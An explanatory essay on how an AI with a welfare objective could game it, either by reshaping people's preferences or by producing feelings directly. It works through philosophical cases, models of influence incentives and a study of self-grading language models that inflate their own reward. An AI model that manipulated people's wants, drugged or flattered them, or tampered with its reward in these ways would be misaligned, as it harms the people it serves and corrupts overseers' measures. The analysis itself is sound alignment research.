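# Preference shaping and direct hedonic intervention: two ways an AI could game a welfare target

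## Two welfare targets and what it means to game them

A welfare target is an objective for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores outcomes by how well people's lives go. To specify one, designers need a theory of what makes a life go well, which philosophers have disagreed about since at least Plato. Two of these theories look simple enough to build into an AI. According to one, a life goes well when it feels good; according to the other, it goes well when the person gets what they want. An AI can game a target based on either theory. It can make people feel good by producing the feeling directly, without anything that normally causes it, or it can satisfy people's wants by changing what they want.

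### Feeling good and getting what you want

Philosophers use "well-being" and "welfare" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else, the way money is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of a novel as well as that of a hot bath. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured it by intensity and duration. A *hedonic target* is an objective based on this view, and it scores outcomes by how good or bad people feel.

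Desire theories identify well-being with the satisfaction of a person's desires or preferences, and a *preference target* scores outcomes by how far people's preferences are satisfied. In the technical sense used here, a preference that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so, as Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. The person needn't feel fulfilled or even find out. In an example from Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), someone who wants to have climbed Everest wants to have actually climbed it; a convincing false memory of the summit would not satisfy that desire.

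Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Neither target includes such a list.

Most of the time, the choice between the two targets makes little difference. If a man soaked by rain wants to be dry and finds a towel and a warm room, he gets what he wanted and feels better, so both scores go up. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that his self-regarding preferences and his happiness overlap by roughly 90%, and his case is probably not unusual. The Happier Lives Institute likewise expects a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved to do well on every plausible theory. But the two scores can differ even in ordinary survey data. A high income does more for people's overall life satisfaction, which the institute treats as a rough proxy for their desires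 about life as a whole, than for how they feel from moment to moment.

The two targets can disagree, as in one of Tomasik's examples. While a friend is in the shower, you read her diary, which is marked private, and she never finds out. Suppose also that it doesn't change how you treat her afterwards. Her feelings are then exactly what they would have been, so a hedonic target registers no loss, but a preference target does because she wanted nobody to read the diary. The opposite can also happen. A monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling gets what he wants but feels worse.

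### The world and the person

An AI told to keep a greenhouse at 22 degrees has only the air inside to work on, leaving aside tricks with the thermometer, which will matter later. A target that refers to a person's mental state is different in kind, because the score then depends partly on the person, whom the AI can also influence.

For the preference target this is easy to write down. Let $P$ be the set of things a person wants, $s_p$ the strength of each want, and $W$ the state of the world. A simple version of the score adds up the satisfied wants and subtracts the frustrated ones:

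$$S(P,W)=\sum_{p\in P} s_p\,m_p(W)$$

where $m_p(W)$ is $+1$ if the world is as the want requires and $-1$ if it isn't. An optimiser, meaning any system that searches for whatever actions score highest, can raise $S$ by acting on $W$. It can also raise $S$ by acting on $P$, and nothing in the formula marks $P$ as off limits.

In Zinke's example, a woman called Ann prefers an apple to a banana. One can get her the apple, or get her to prefer the banana she already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wants an apple with strength 5 and has only a banana, so the score is $-5$. Getting her the apple raises it to $+5$. Persuading her to want the banana just as much, and no longer want the apple, has the same effect and may well be easier. Making her crave the banana with strength 9 raises the score to $+9$, which no amount of fruit could achieve if her tastes stayed the same. The same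 reasoning is more troubling when the stakes are higher. If Ben is starving, one can give him food or try to make him want to die. People who discuss preference utilitarianism (the moral theory on which the right action is the one that maximises overall preference satisfaction) usually assume, without saying so, that one gives him the food. Zinke points out that the theory as stated doesn't contain that assumption, because it counts satisfaction regardless of how it came about.

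A hedonic target, following Bentham, scores a person's feelings added up over time, $H=\int f(t)\,dt$, where $f$ is positive for pleasure and negative for pain. What a person feels at a given moment depends on what is happening to them and on the state of their brain, so an AI can try to raise the score by changing either. It could find them a job they like or introduce them to people they get on with, or it could act on their brain directly. Unlike a preference target, a hedonic target doesn't compare what the person wants with the state of the world. If the AI can produce the feeling through the brain alone, the score no longer depends on events.

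*Preference shaping* raises the preference score by changing what people want instead of changing the world to fit what they want. *Direct hedonic intervention* raises the hedonic score by producing feelings without the events or activities that would normally cause them.

Philosophers have imagined pure cases of both preference shaping and direct hedonic intervention. Derek Parfit described a drug, free and in endless supply, that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The addict satisfies that desire at once each morning, so his count of satisfied desires rises without his enjoying any of it. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is a case of direct hedonic intervention. It gives a person whatever experiences they would most enjoy while they lie plugged in and unaware of it. Someone in the machine who thinks he is writing a great novel feels wonderful,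 but his desire to write one goes unfulfilled. There is some reason to think that the two routes are also separate in the brain. Tomasik notes that liking and wanting seem to be different brain systems, and that people with electrodes in their heads may want the stimulation without enjoying it.

Less exotic cases tend to mix preference shaping with direct hedonic intervention. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, but gives them higher well-being over their lifetime. The post allows that gain to include more satisfied desires as well as better feelings, so one pill could raise both scores. The influence doesn't have to come from a drug. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), an assistant is trained to maximise the future satisfaction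 of a woman called Alice, and its best course is to ignore her initial wishes and support her routine unhealthy eating.

People can play the trick on themselves, for that matter. Happier Lives Institute describes an objection called "automaximisation", aimed at theories on which the desires that count are the ones people choose for themselves. If that were right, anybody could have an excellent life by choosing to desire only what is trivially easy to get, such as having hair. (Or not having hair, as the case may be.)

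### Where the question came from

In May 2007, a user called DanielLC asked a question on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If preference utilitarianism is about making people's preferences and the universe coincide, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than ..." In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai applied this question to a superintelligent AI programmed to add up the utilities of everyone who ever exists in a given history of the world. Such an AI might persuade people to be more satisfied with the universe as it is, or it might kill everyone and create new people who are easier to please. Wei Dai considered counting only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision, but this fix has its own difficulties.

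The philosophical worry is older than the forum. Zinke quotes John Rawls, who observed in 1982 that someone for whom satisfaction is all that matters must be ready to drop attachments and loyalties whenever doing so promises more of it. Parfit's drug dates from 1984. The hedonic side in AI begins with Bill Hibbard's proposal for machines that learn to read human happiness and promote it. Rawls and Parfit had described what the theory would permit, and DanielLC added the word "easier". This matters because an optimiser that has both routes available and is penalised for effort will often have a reason to prefer one of them.

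### False records and tampered rewards

Nobody can observe $S$ or $H$ directly. Psychologists measure happiness with self-reports and daily questionnaires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and economists turned to preferences partly because choices are observable, while pleasure and pain are private and hard to measure. An AI with a welfare target would presumably rely on similar evidence, which can be faked. *Measurement tampering* means falsifying the record of welfare without changing the person's wants or feelings, for example by rewriting the answers to a happiness survey. In the greenhouse, the equivalent is holding a match under the thermometer to raise its reading.

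In principle, an honest interviewer could tell this apart from the two routes above by repeating the survey. If the AI faked the answers, the score will fall back to where it was. If the AI got Ann to crave the banana, she will tell the new interviewer, sincerely and correctly, that she has exactly what she wants. Someone under direct hedonic intervention will also answer sincerely and correctly when asked how he feels.

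An AI can also tamper with its own reward signal, the number that its training pushes it to increase. AI researchers usually call this "wireheading", which causes a lot of confusion here because the word originally meant something else. It comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively, and from science fiction about people who do the same. Wireheading in that older sense is a case of direct hedonic intervention, and the person feels the pleasure. Wireheading in the AI sense only raises a number inside a training process, which does not require any human to feel anything.

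Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define the AI sense of wireheading precisely. They separate the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the system's sensors or graders report. Wireheading is any action that changes the report by some means other than changing the state. They prove that if tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1 per step, and honest work earns at most some $r<1$, the best policy tampers at every step. This is because a system that does one step of honest work and then always tampers receives at least $1-r$ less reward than one that tampers from the start.

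They then trained two language models (of 7 and 8 billion parameters) under three arrangements. In the first, the model graded its own answers and the grade was its reward. In the second, it graded itself but the reward came from outside. In the third, there was no self-grading. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries and its own grade was the reward, that reward rose to around 0.95 out of 1 while measured accuracy was about 0.05. With no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Wireheading accounts for only part of the inflation, since the model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when the grade was its reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The models are small and this is about the simplest form of tampering there is, but the example is useful because it doesn't involve anyone's wants or moods.

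Faking a survey and wireheading in this sense can overlap: if the survey answers feed the AI's reward, then faking them is both. Africa and Ting draw a more important distinction between interfering with a measurement and exploiting a reward that measures exactly what it was designed to measure, when that is a poor proxy for what the designers wanted. Preference shaping and direct hedonic intervention are of the second kind. This matters for the choice of remedy, because an architecture in which the AI can't get at its own reward signal addresses interference, but a tamper-proof happiness meter wouldn't stop an AI from drugging people.

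### What makes a high score "gaming"

*Gaming the target* means scoring well on the stated objective by a route its designers would reject. Ann does have what she wants, and the man in Nozick's machine does feel marvellous, so the AI has met the target in both cases. Either the target is a bad account of welfare, or it is a decent one and the fault lies in how the AI pursued it.

Voorhoeve (2006) argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that two facts together undermine the case for identifying welfare with preference satisfaction: people care about which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which preferences are good to have.

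One can blame how the AI pursues the target rather than the target itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. Someone might hold that a certain change would make your life go better and also that nobody may impose it on you. On this view, the AI lacks a rule about permissible means. Zinke tries out such a rule for preferences, which is to satisfy the ones people actually have first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. She finds that the rule gives sensible answers but that preference utilitarianism can't justify it. The natural reasons for it concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own preferences, and a theory that counts only satisfaction has no natural place for those.

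Not all preference change is gaming, and Zinke thinks some of it is right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix, her parents would do well to get her interested in painting, sport or punk. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea while the other wants the mountains, somebody's preference has to change. Plenty of designers would be happy for an AI to help in cases like these. But the welfare score rises in the same way whether parents encourage a new hobby or an AI engineers a craving for bananas, so something other than the score has to distinguish the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act on human preferences and values. It argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that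 respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

Some philosophers deny that there is anything wrong here. A consistent hedonist says that the experience machine would make your life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the current habit of dismissing hedonism after a quick appeal to the experience machine, since our intuitions about the machine may be mistaken. On the preference side, Zinke imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied desire and installs very strong desires for whatever is already the case. She finds it counterintuitive that everyone ought to be plugged in, but tells readers who don't that "that's fine!" and that the rest of her paper will not interest them.

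The comments under *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* show the same split among people who weren't writing as professional philosophers. One commenter thought it would be no disaster if an AI persuaded people that things are pretty nice the way they are, since much traditional wisdom recommends learning to enjoy life as you find it. Another asked what would be wrong with wireheading, in the human sense, if the damage heroin does to health and society were dealt with. The reply was that people choosing it for themselves differs from a clever AI choosing it for them. That objection is about who makes the choice, not whether the result is pleasant, and neither $S$ nor $H$ has a term for who chooses.

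## How a preference target rewards changing what people want

Persuading Ann to want her banana raises the preference score by changing one want. Zinke extends this idea to everything a person wants, which gives a general way to get a very high score without changing anything outside people's heads.

### Delete and implant

Her machine deletes the unsatisfied preferences, then implants the strongest possible ones for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon happens to be even, it makes Ann want that intensely, and if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, it makes her want that too.

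A made-up example shows why the second step matters more than the first. Suppose Ann has ten wants of strength 5, and the world satisfies six of them, so her score $S$ is $30-20=10$. An AI that changes only the world can raise her score to at most 50, by satisfying the other four. Deleting those four wants instead raises it only to 30. But if the strongest possible want has strength 10, the AI can then add another 10 for each fact it makes Ann care about. The third such fact takes her score to 60, and there are a great many more facts to use. In general, the score for a fixed set of wants $P$ can never exceed $\sum_{p\in P} s_p$, and implanting wants raises that ceiling. So even an AI powerful enough to give everyone everything they now want could score higher by using the recipe.

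If everyone plugs into what Zinke calls the "preference adjustment machine", they all end up wanting the world as it is. (Creating extra people with easily satisfied wants would raise the total further, which is a separate problem.) Banning new wants wouldn't rescue the theory, in Zinke's view, because the machine is just as counterintuitive if it may only redirect wants that people already have. In the example, redirecting Ann's four frustrated wants to things that are already true gives a score of 50, exactly what she'd get if the AI satisfied them, so the AI would choose whichever takes fewer resources.

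An AI with no reason to tamper with its reward signal may still have reason to change what people want. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an AI that judges each plan by its current estimate of what people value, instead of by the reward it predicts the plan will produce. A plan to seize the reward signal scores badly on that estimate, so the AI has no reason to wirehead in the AI sense. But even if it has correctly worked out that what matters is what people want, it may still gain by making those wants easier to satisfy, for instance with a drug that leaves people caring only about taking the drug. Demski and Garrabrant see a pattern here, that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," and they call this case the human manipulation problem.

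### Wanting not to be changed

The obvious defence is that people don't want anyone to change what they want. Ann wants to be a pop star and wants nobody to talk her out of it. Zinke says she very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a *higher-order preference*; wanting not to want a drug is another example. If such preferences are common and strong, the preference target already penalises changing what people want, because doing so frustrates them.

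Zinke replies that this defence works only if the AI changes the preferences in the wrong order. Suppose Ann's ambition has a strength of 5 and her wish for non-interference a strength of 8 (invented numbers again). At the start the ambition is frustrated and the wish is satisfied, so her score is $-5+8=3$. If the AI switches her ambition straight from pop music to painting, which she can achieve, her score becomes $+5-8=-3$, and the defence holds. But the AI could start with the higher-order preference. Removing the wish for non-interference temporarily lowers the score to $-5$, and then changing the ambition raises it to $+5$, which is better than where she began. If the AI instead reverses the wish, so that Ann is glad to have had help in finding new ambitions, the total is $+13$. No higher-order preference blocks the change at any stage, because the AI changes the relevant one before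 it can be violated. If a person's preferences about preferences go up for ever, so that there is no top level to start from, Zinke would have the AI change all the relevant ones at once.

She grants that this is "quite demanding" in practice, but sets the difficulty aside because practical limits don't affect which outcomes are better, which is her subject. Those limits do matter for an AI. Nobody can currently rearrange Ann's mind level by level, but ordinary persuasion sometimes follows the same order. For example, someone who wants to change your politics may begin by persuading you that it's narrow-minded to resist new ideas.

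Some preferences can't be changed without violating them, whatever the AI changes first. Suppose Ann prefers that *this very preference* be left alone. Because it is about itself, it has no place in the hierarchy. Zinke isn't certain that such self-referential preferences make sense. If they do, she says, violating one could still be worth it for all the others the change would satisfy. When a score adds up satisfaction, enough other preferences can always outweigh one of finite strength. A designer could give this one infinite weight, but the system would then be following a rule against interference and no longer simply maximising satisfaction.

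However, the reply works only if a preference stops counting once it is gone. Ann used to want nobody ever to change her ambition, and somebody did. If her old wish still counts, it has been frustrated, and removing it first achieved nothing. Whoever designs the target has to decide whether to count it. Counting it leads towards initial evaluation, which judges the whole future by the preferences a person had at the start and has problems of its own.

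### Preferences about a whole life

A different defence is to ignore particular desires and count only people's preferences about their lives, or parts of their lives, as a whole. Parfit (1984) reaches this view in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* by considering a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose each morning.

Parfit uses the case against what he calls Summative theories, which add everything up, as $S$ does. He supposes that you'd rather not become an addict and would always regret it. But the regret is mild, since the drug is harmless and never runs out, whereas the morning desire is extremely strong. If the regret lowers your score by 3 points a day and the satisfied desire raises it by 10, you are 7 points better off every day for the rest of your life. A Summative theory therefore implies that whoever injects you has done you a favour, which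 Parfit finds implausible.

He considers an easy repair, leaving out any desire that the person would prefer not to have. That would exclude the morning craving, but it would also exclude the desire of someone in agony for the agony to stop, because they would prefer not to have that desire either. The repaired theory then implies that great pain can't be bad for you. A rule telling an AI not to count wants that people wish they didn't have would face the same difficulty.

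Parfit's answer is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you prefer not to be an addict, so by this measure you are better off without the addiction. Your desire for the drug each morning doesn't count separately because you already took it into account when you formed the global preference.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts both the appeal to global desires and Parfit's case itself. He finds it unclear what "global" covers. The desire to become a philosopher is about as large as desires get, but it isn't about one's whole life. And a person who wants an injection this morning can consider that injection as a whole, so the craving seems to count as global too. He also finds it hard to imagine someone strongly wanting something, knowing that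 it is happening and still wanting it while it happens, yet getting no pleasure from it. If the injections are pleasant, Parfit has done roughly what a friend does in introducing you to a healthy food that you come to crave and can always get. You would still wish not to be addicted. Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing, and says the best thing would be to get rid of the aversion.

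He may be right about the person in the example. As advice to an AI, however, it amounts to changing the higher-order preference next.

Parfit's answer, that only global preferences count, means an AI gains nothing from the drug if it can create cravings but can't alter anyone's view of their life. The answer fails against an AI that can change global preferences as well. Parfit has in mind cases where the person would globally prefer the other life "whichever way his actual life went". That is true in his example because the addict goes on regretting the addiction. It would no longer be true if a second drug made people proud to be addicts, because they would prefer one life before the injection and the other afterwards.

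We then need a way to compare lives in which a person would have different preferences. Parfit argues that we should consider the preferences the person would have in each alternative, and that the best alternative is the one in which the strongest of them would be satisfied. This avoids a contradiction that can arise if we judge only by the preferences you actually end up with. If you stay at home to read *King Lear*, you may be glad all evening that you didn't go to a party, but if you had gone, you might have been just as glad that you did. Each evening would then be better than the other. But an AI can still game Parfit's rule if it changes your preferences thoroughly enough. If you are mildly attached to your present life and would be fervently attached to the addict's life after both drugs, the rule ranks the addict's life higher.

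Heathwood gives a fuller version of the same problem, which he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with new friends you have no wish to know and a career that doesn't interest you, and you will never see your present friends and family again. You also get a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want all of this and stops you missing what you left. More of your desires will be satisfied than if you stay. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but says that he would refuse the offer and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, though he leaves open why.

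Judging the new life by your present desires would give the answer that most people want, but Heathwood thinks the other implications are too hard to accept. Suppose you have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if you did. By your present desires, your usual dull dinner is better for you. A more serious problem is that the Brand-New Life is then worse than your old life if you refuse it and better if you accept it.

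Insisting on honesty does not help either, because a person can come to care about different things without being deceived. In the case of the pill that replaces someone's career and loved ones, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* stipulates that his beliefs about his new life and relationships are accurate.

### The same problem in a step-by-step model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, formulates the problem in the mathematics AI researchers use for systems that act over time. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy (the rule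 for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects how the person evaluates things, so it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function becomes

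$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so an action $a_t$ can move the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the person from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. This is the earlier pair of $W$ and $P$, set in motion.

A single step may now score high under one cognitive state and low under another, and nothing in the model determines which score to use. *Real-time evaluation* judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

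$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Scoring each moment by the preferences a person has at the time sounds fair, since the person living through the moment judges it. Some systems already optimise something close to this. When a recommender system learns to maximise clicks, each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with a man called Bob. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob hates the idea of seeing this material. He gives the first influence step $-100$, and would give $+10$ to a step where the AI does nothing. Once influenced, Bob gives $+100$ to every further influence step and $-100$ to a step without one. Adding up the real-time scores, with Bob starting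 in his natural state, gives these totals:

| Number of steps | AI always influences Bob | AI always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence gives a higher total from the third step onwards. Natural Bob's objection counts only once, as the $-100$ at the start, because nobody holds it after that step. The AI doesn't need Zinke's careful ordering, since it can openly violate the higher-order preference and make up the loss within two steps.

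This is a case of an *influence incentive*, which exists when every policy that is best for the objective makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. The way they would develop if the AI did nothing is called the *natural preference change*. An influence incentive can exist even if the best policies change Bob's preferences only as a side effect. The AI doesn't have to intend anything or represent his beliefs as something it could exploit.

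### What a long horizon does

Bob's numbers are made up, but Theorem 1 in the same work gives a general condition. It concerns a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states, an original and an influenced one. The AI can reach the influenced state only by taking a particular action in a reachable world state, and the change is irreversible. The condition compares two long-run averages of reward per step. The first is what some policy earns after the change, as judged by the influenced person. The second is the most any policy can earn without ever changing the person, as judged by the original person. If the first average is higher, real-time evaluation creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough.

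This happens because influence lowers the total by a limited amount, while the advantage afterwards accumulates at every step. In Bob's case the totals are $100H-200$ for constant influence and $10H$ for doing nothing, so influence gains 90 a step against a one-time loss of 200 and scores higher once $H$ exceeds about 2.2. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but the sums work out the same way since the best policy never lets him. A fixed objection only delays the change. If natural Bob had objected a hundred times more strongly, the AI would have needed about 113 steps instead of three.

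The condition requires only that the changed person be, on average, somewhat easier to please than the original. The theorem doesn't show that the influence is bad for anyone, and it gives no general figure for how long is long enough. It also describes the best policy for an AI that knows how people change, which a real system would have to learn and might not.

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for influence that raises reward only later, but not for influence that raises it immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a system can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned and harder to please later. The system picks clickbait when it looks one step ahead, but mostly shows news over a longer horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

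A defender of real-time evaluation can say that if the numbers for Bob are right, turning him into a conspiracy theorist really is best. Carroll and colleagues answer that this makes two contested assumptions: that a person's well-being can be added up over time, and that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other. The defender might also say that natural Bob has understated his case, because if he truly minds, his objection should grow with the number of years he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But then influenced Bob is entitled to raise his figures in reply, natural Bob can raise his again, and so on without end. These objections seem right, but they show only that real-time evaluation needs a defence, which someone with independent grounds for comparing the two Bobs could still supply.

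### When a change is for the better

Bob's numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she gives a nudge a reward of $-100$. Once energised, she gives nudges $+100$, even those made while she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will feel that the trainer should nudge Diana, although there is also a case for leaving her alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, so if the right answers differ, no formula that takes only these states, actions and rewards as input can get both right.

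So a ban on preference shaping would rule out some help that people are glad to have had. Zinke argues for this with her two cases of the teenager who can't sing and the couple who want different honeymoons. The teenager's preference is impossible to satisfy in practice, and the couple's preferences are impossible to satisfy even in principle, because the two insist on going together. She thinks the cases hold even if one counts only *ideal* preferences, the ones people would have after thinking calmly with all the relevant information. An informed and clear-headed person can still want something unavailable. She adds that one can treat cruel desires as conflicts too, since a person's desire to torture a cat conflicts with the cat's preferences.

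She also puts the burden of proof on those who would leave people's present preferences alone. The idea that satisfying preferences is good has immediate appeal, but the principle that one should satisfy only the preferences people already have is more complicated and needs an argument.

An older debate concerns people who change their own preferences. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person forms or changes it in response to the options available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made such preferences a standard example of irrationality. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from the bad ones by the agent's own appraisal of the preference.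 On his view, a would-be singer who takes up painting and, on reflection, approves of her new ambition has made no mistake. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* also defends adaptive preferences as autonomous for the person who holds them, but urges caution about their role in politics.

The debate about sour grapes changes when someone else controls which options a person has. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that works alongside a person in a cooking game. The person starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, for which they need plates, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more. Let $\theta$ be the weight they put on handling onions, from 0 to 1. Each onion delivered moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, so three onions take it from 0 to 0.875. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a person who loves handling onions has more to enjoy. A robot that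 maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. The robot doesn't need to persuade the person, who adapts to the available options much as Bruckner's agents do and may well approve of the result.

Under Zinke's rule, one should change preferences only where satisfying them is impossible, but an AI may be able to *make* it impossible. One could amend the rule to exclude obstacles the AI created, but applying it would then require information about who caused each obstacle, which a preference score doesn't contain.

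Bruckner's test has the same problem as the appeal to higher-order preferences. A person's appraisal of their own preferences is also an attitude, and an AI can change it before changing the preferences themselves. The test is more useful where the AI has not interfered with the person's judgement, but establishing that would require an independent account of which influences on judgement are acceptable.

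Zinke doubts that preference utilitarianism can supply such an account, and she fears that most variants of her rule share its problem. She mentions one possible variant that separates deliberate from unconscious adaptation, following Elster, and another based on Bruckner's reflective endorsement. Each may sort the cases correctly, but the reason for adopting it would presumably be autonomy again. A preference utilitarian can say that people want to direct their own lives, and that this want counts like any other. But then an AI can also satisfy, outweigh or remove it like any other.

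## How a hedonic target rewards acting directly on feelings

A hedonic target depends only on how Ann feels, so it gives an AI no reason to make her want her banana unless wanting it makes her feel better. Several things normally have to happen before a person has a feeling, and an AI can skip most of them.

### From event to feeling

Suppose that on Ann's birthday a friend drives across town with a cake. Ann sees the friend at the door and takes the visit to mean that somebody cares about her, and this makes her happy. Psychologists call the middle step *appraisal*, a judgement of what an event means for the person concerned. If $e$ is the event, and $P$, $A$ and $F$ stand for perception, appraisal and the production of feeling, then

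$$f=F(A(P(e)))$$

where $f$ is the feeling that the hedonic score $H$ adds up over time. Real people are less orderly than this, since mood also affects appraisal (a miserable Ann might decide that the friend came out of pity). But the formula makes it easy to see where an optimiser can get in. Once the AI controls the output of one step, nothing before that step makes any difference to the score.

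| What the AI acts on | Example | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Remind the friend to visit | The friend exists, is free and cares about Ann |
| Perception | Forge a loving message from the friend | Ann believes the message and goes on believing it |
| Appraisal | Tell Ann that everyone admires her | Ann is open to flattery |
| Mood, through content | Play her funny clips | Ann watches them and finds them funny |
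| Brain chemistry | Give her a drug | Her body responds to it |
| Brain tissue | Stimulate her brain with a current | The electrode is in the right place |

Each method in the table requires less from the world than the one above it. The visit requires a friend, while the electrode would work even if Ann didn't remember that it's her birthday. But a method that requires less from the world isn't necessarily easier for the AI to use. A chatbot can easily flatter Ann but has no way to operate on her brain, so it would be likely to learn flattery as a shortcut. A system with laboratories and surgical robots could use any method in the table.

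People already use many of these methods on themselves. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* counts art and parties among the ways civilisation stimulates pleasure centres, and gives alcoholism as an example of a method effective enough to incapacitate people. It focuses on stronger methods that could spread as pure knowledge, like the cheap home-made drug in a novel by the Strugatsky brothers.

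Some of these cases are not direct hedonic intervention. A comedy makes people laugh at things that never happened, but watching one is an activity that normally causes amusement. The forged message is different, because Ann is happy about a kindness her friend never showed. It is harder to classify an AI that plays clips for Ann all day so that she won't notice her friends have stopped calling.

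### Smiles without happiness

Happiness in turn produces signs that a camera or microphone can pick up, such as smiles and changes in the voice. An AI with a hedonic target would have to work from these signs, and one of the earliest proposals for such an AI relied on them.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and could value things such as people's health and wealth. Hibbard thought it dangerous to reduce these values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to kill unhappy people.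 He therefore used a mother as his model, since she values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

It is quite easy to produce a smile without happiness. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne made a patient "grin idiotically", as Smithsonian Magazine describes it, by touching electrical calipers to his face.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised two objections to Hibbard's proposal in one sentence of a mailing-list message in May 2003. He wrote that Hibbard's standard would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, and by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a later version of the mannequin objection, the AI fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. The mannequins would raise the reading on a smile detector even if nobody were happy, so they are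 a failure of the *proxy*, the measurable thing that stands in for happiness. The drug is not a proxy failure, because everyone on it would be happy and a perfectly accurate happiness meter would show that. Yudkowsky also warned that testing might reveal neither problem, because a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would try to promote happiness over the long term rather than chase immediate signals. It would first develop a model of the world in which happiness goes with a loving family, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this with his own marriage. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape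 recording.

This is a good answer to the heroin case, because a machine that looked far enough ahead would foresee the misery and avoid the drug. But it depends on the drug having bad effects later, and an AI able to design drugs would look for one without any. A better model of what causes happiness also contains more shortcuts to it. The example of his wife seems to work against his argument. Because he cares about her, the sound matters to him as a sign of how she is, and he doesn't want the tape recording. A machine reinforced by the sound has no such concern for her unless somebody gives it one.

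Three years later Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. Hibbard objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's story could take over the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley from a human face, a distinction that even simple neural networks can learn. Later work supports Hibbard on recognition. In 2012 researchers at MIT described a system that could pick out smiles of frustration, which appear faster than smiles of delight, more than 90% of the time, while people did worse than chance.

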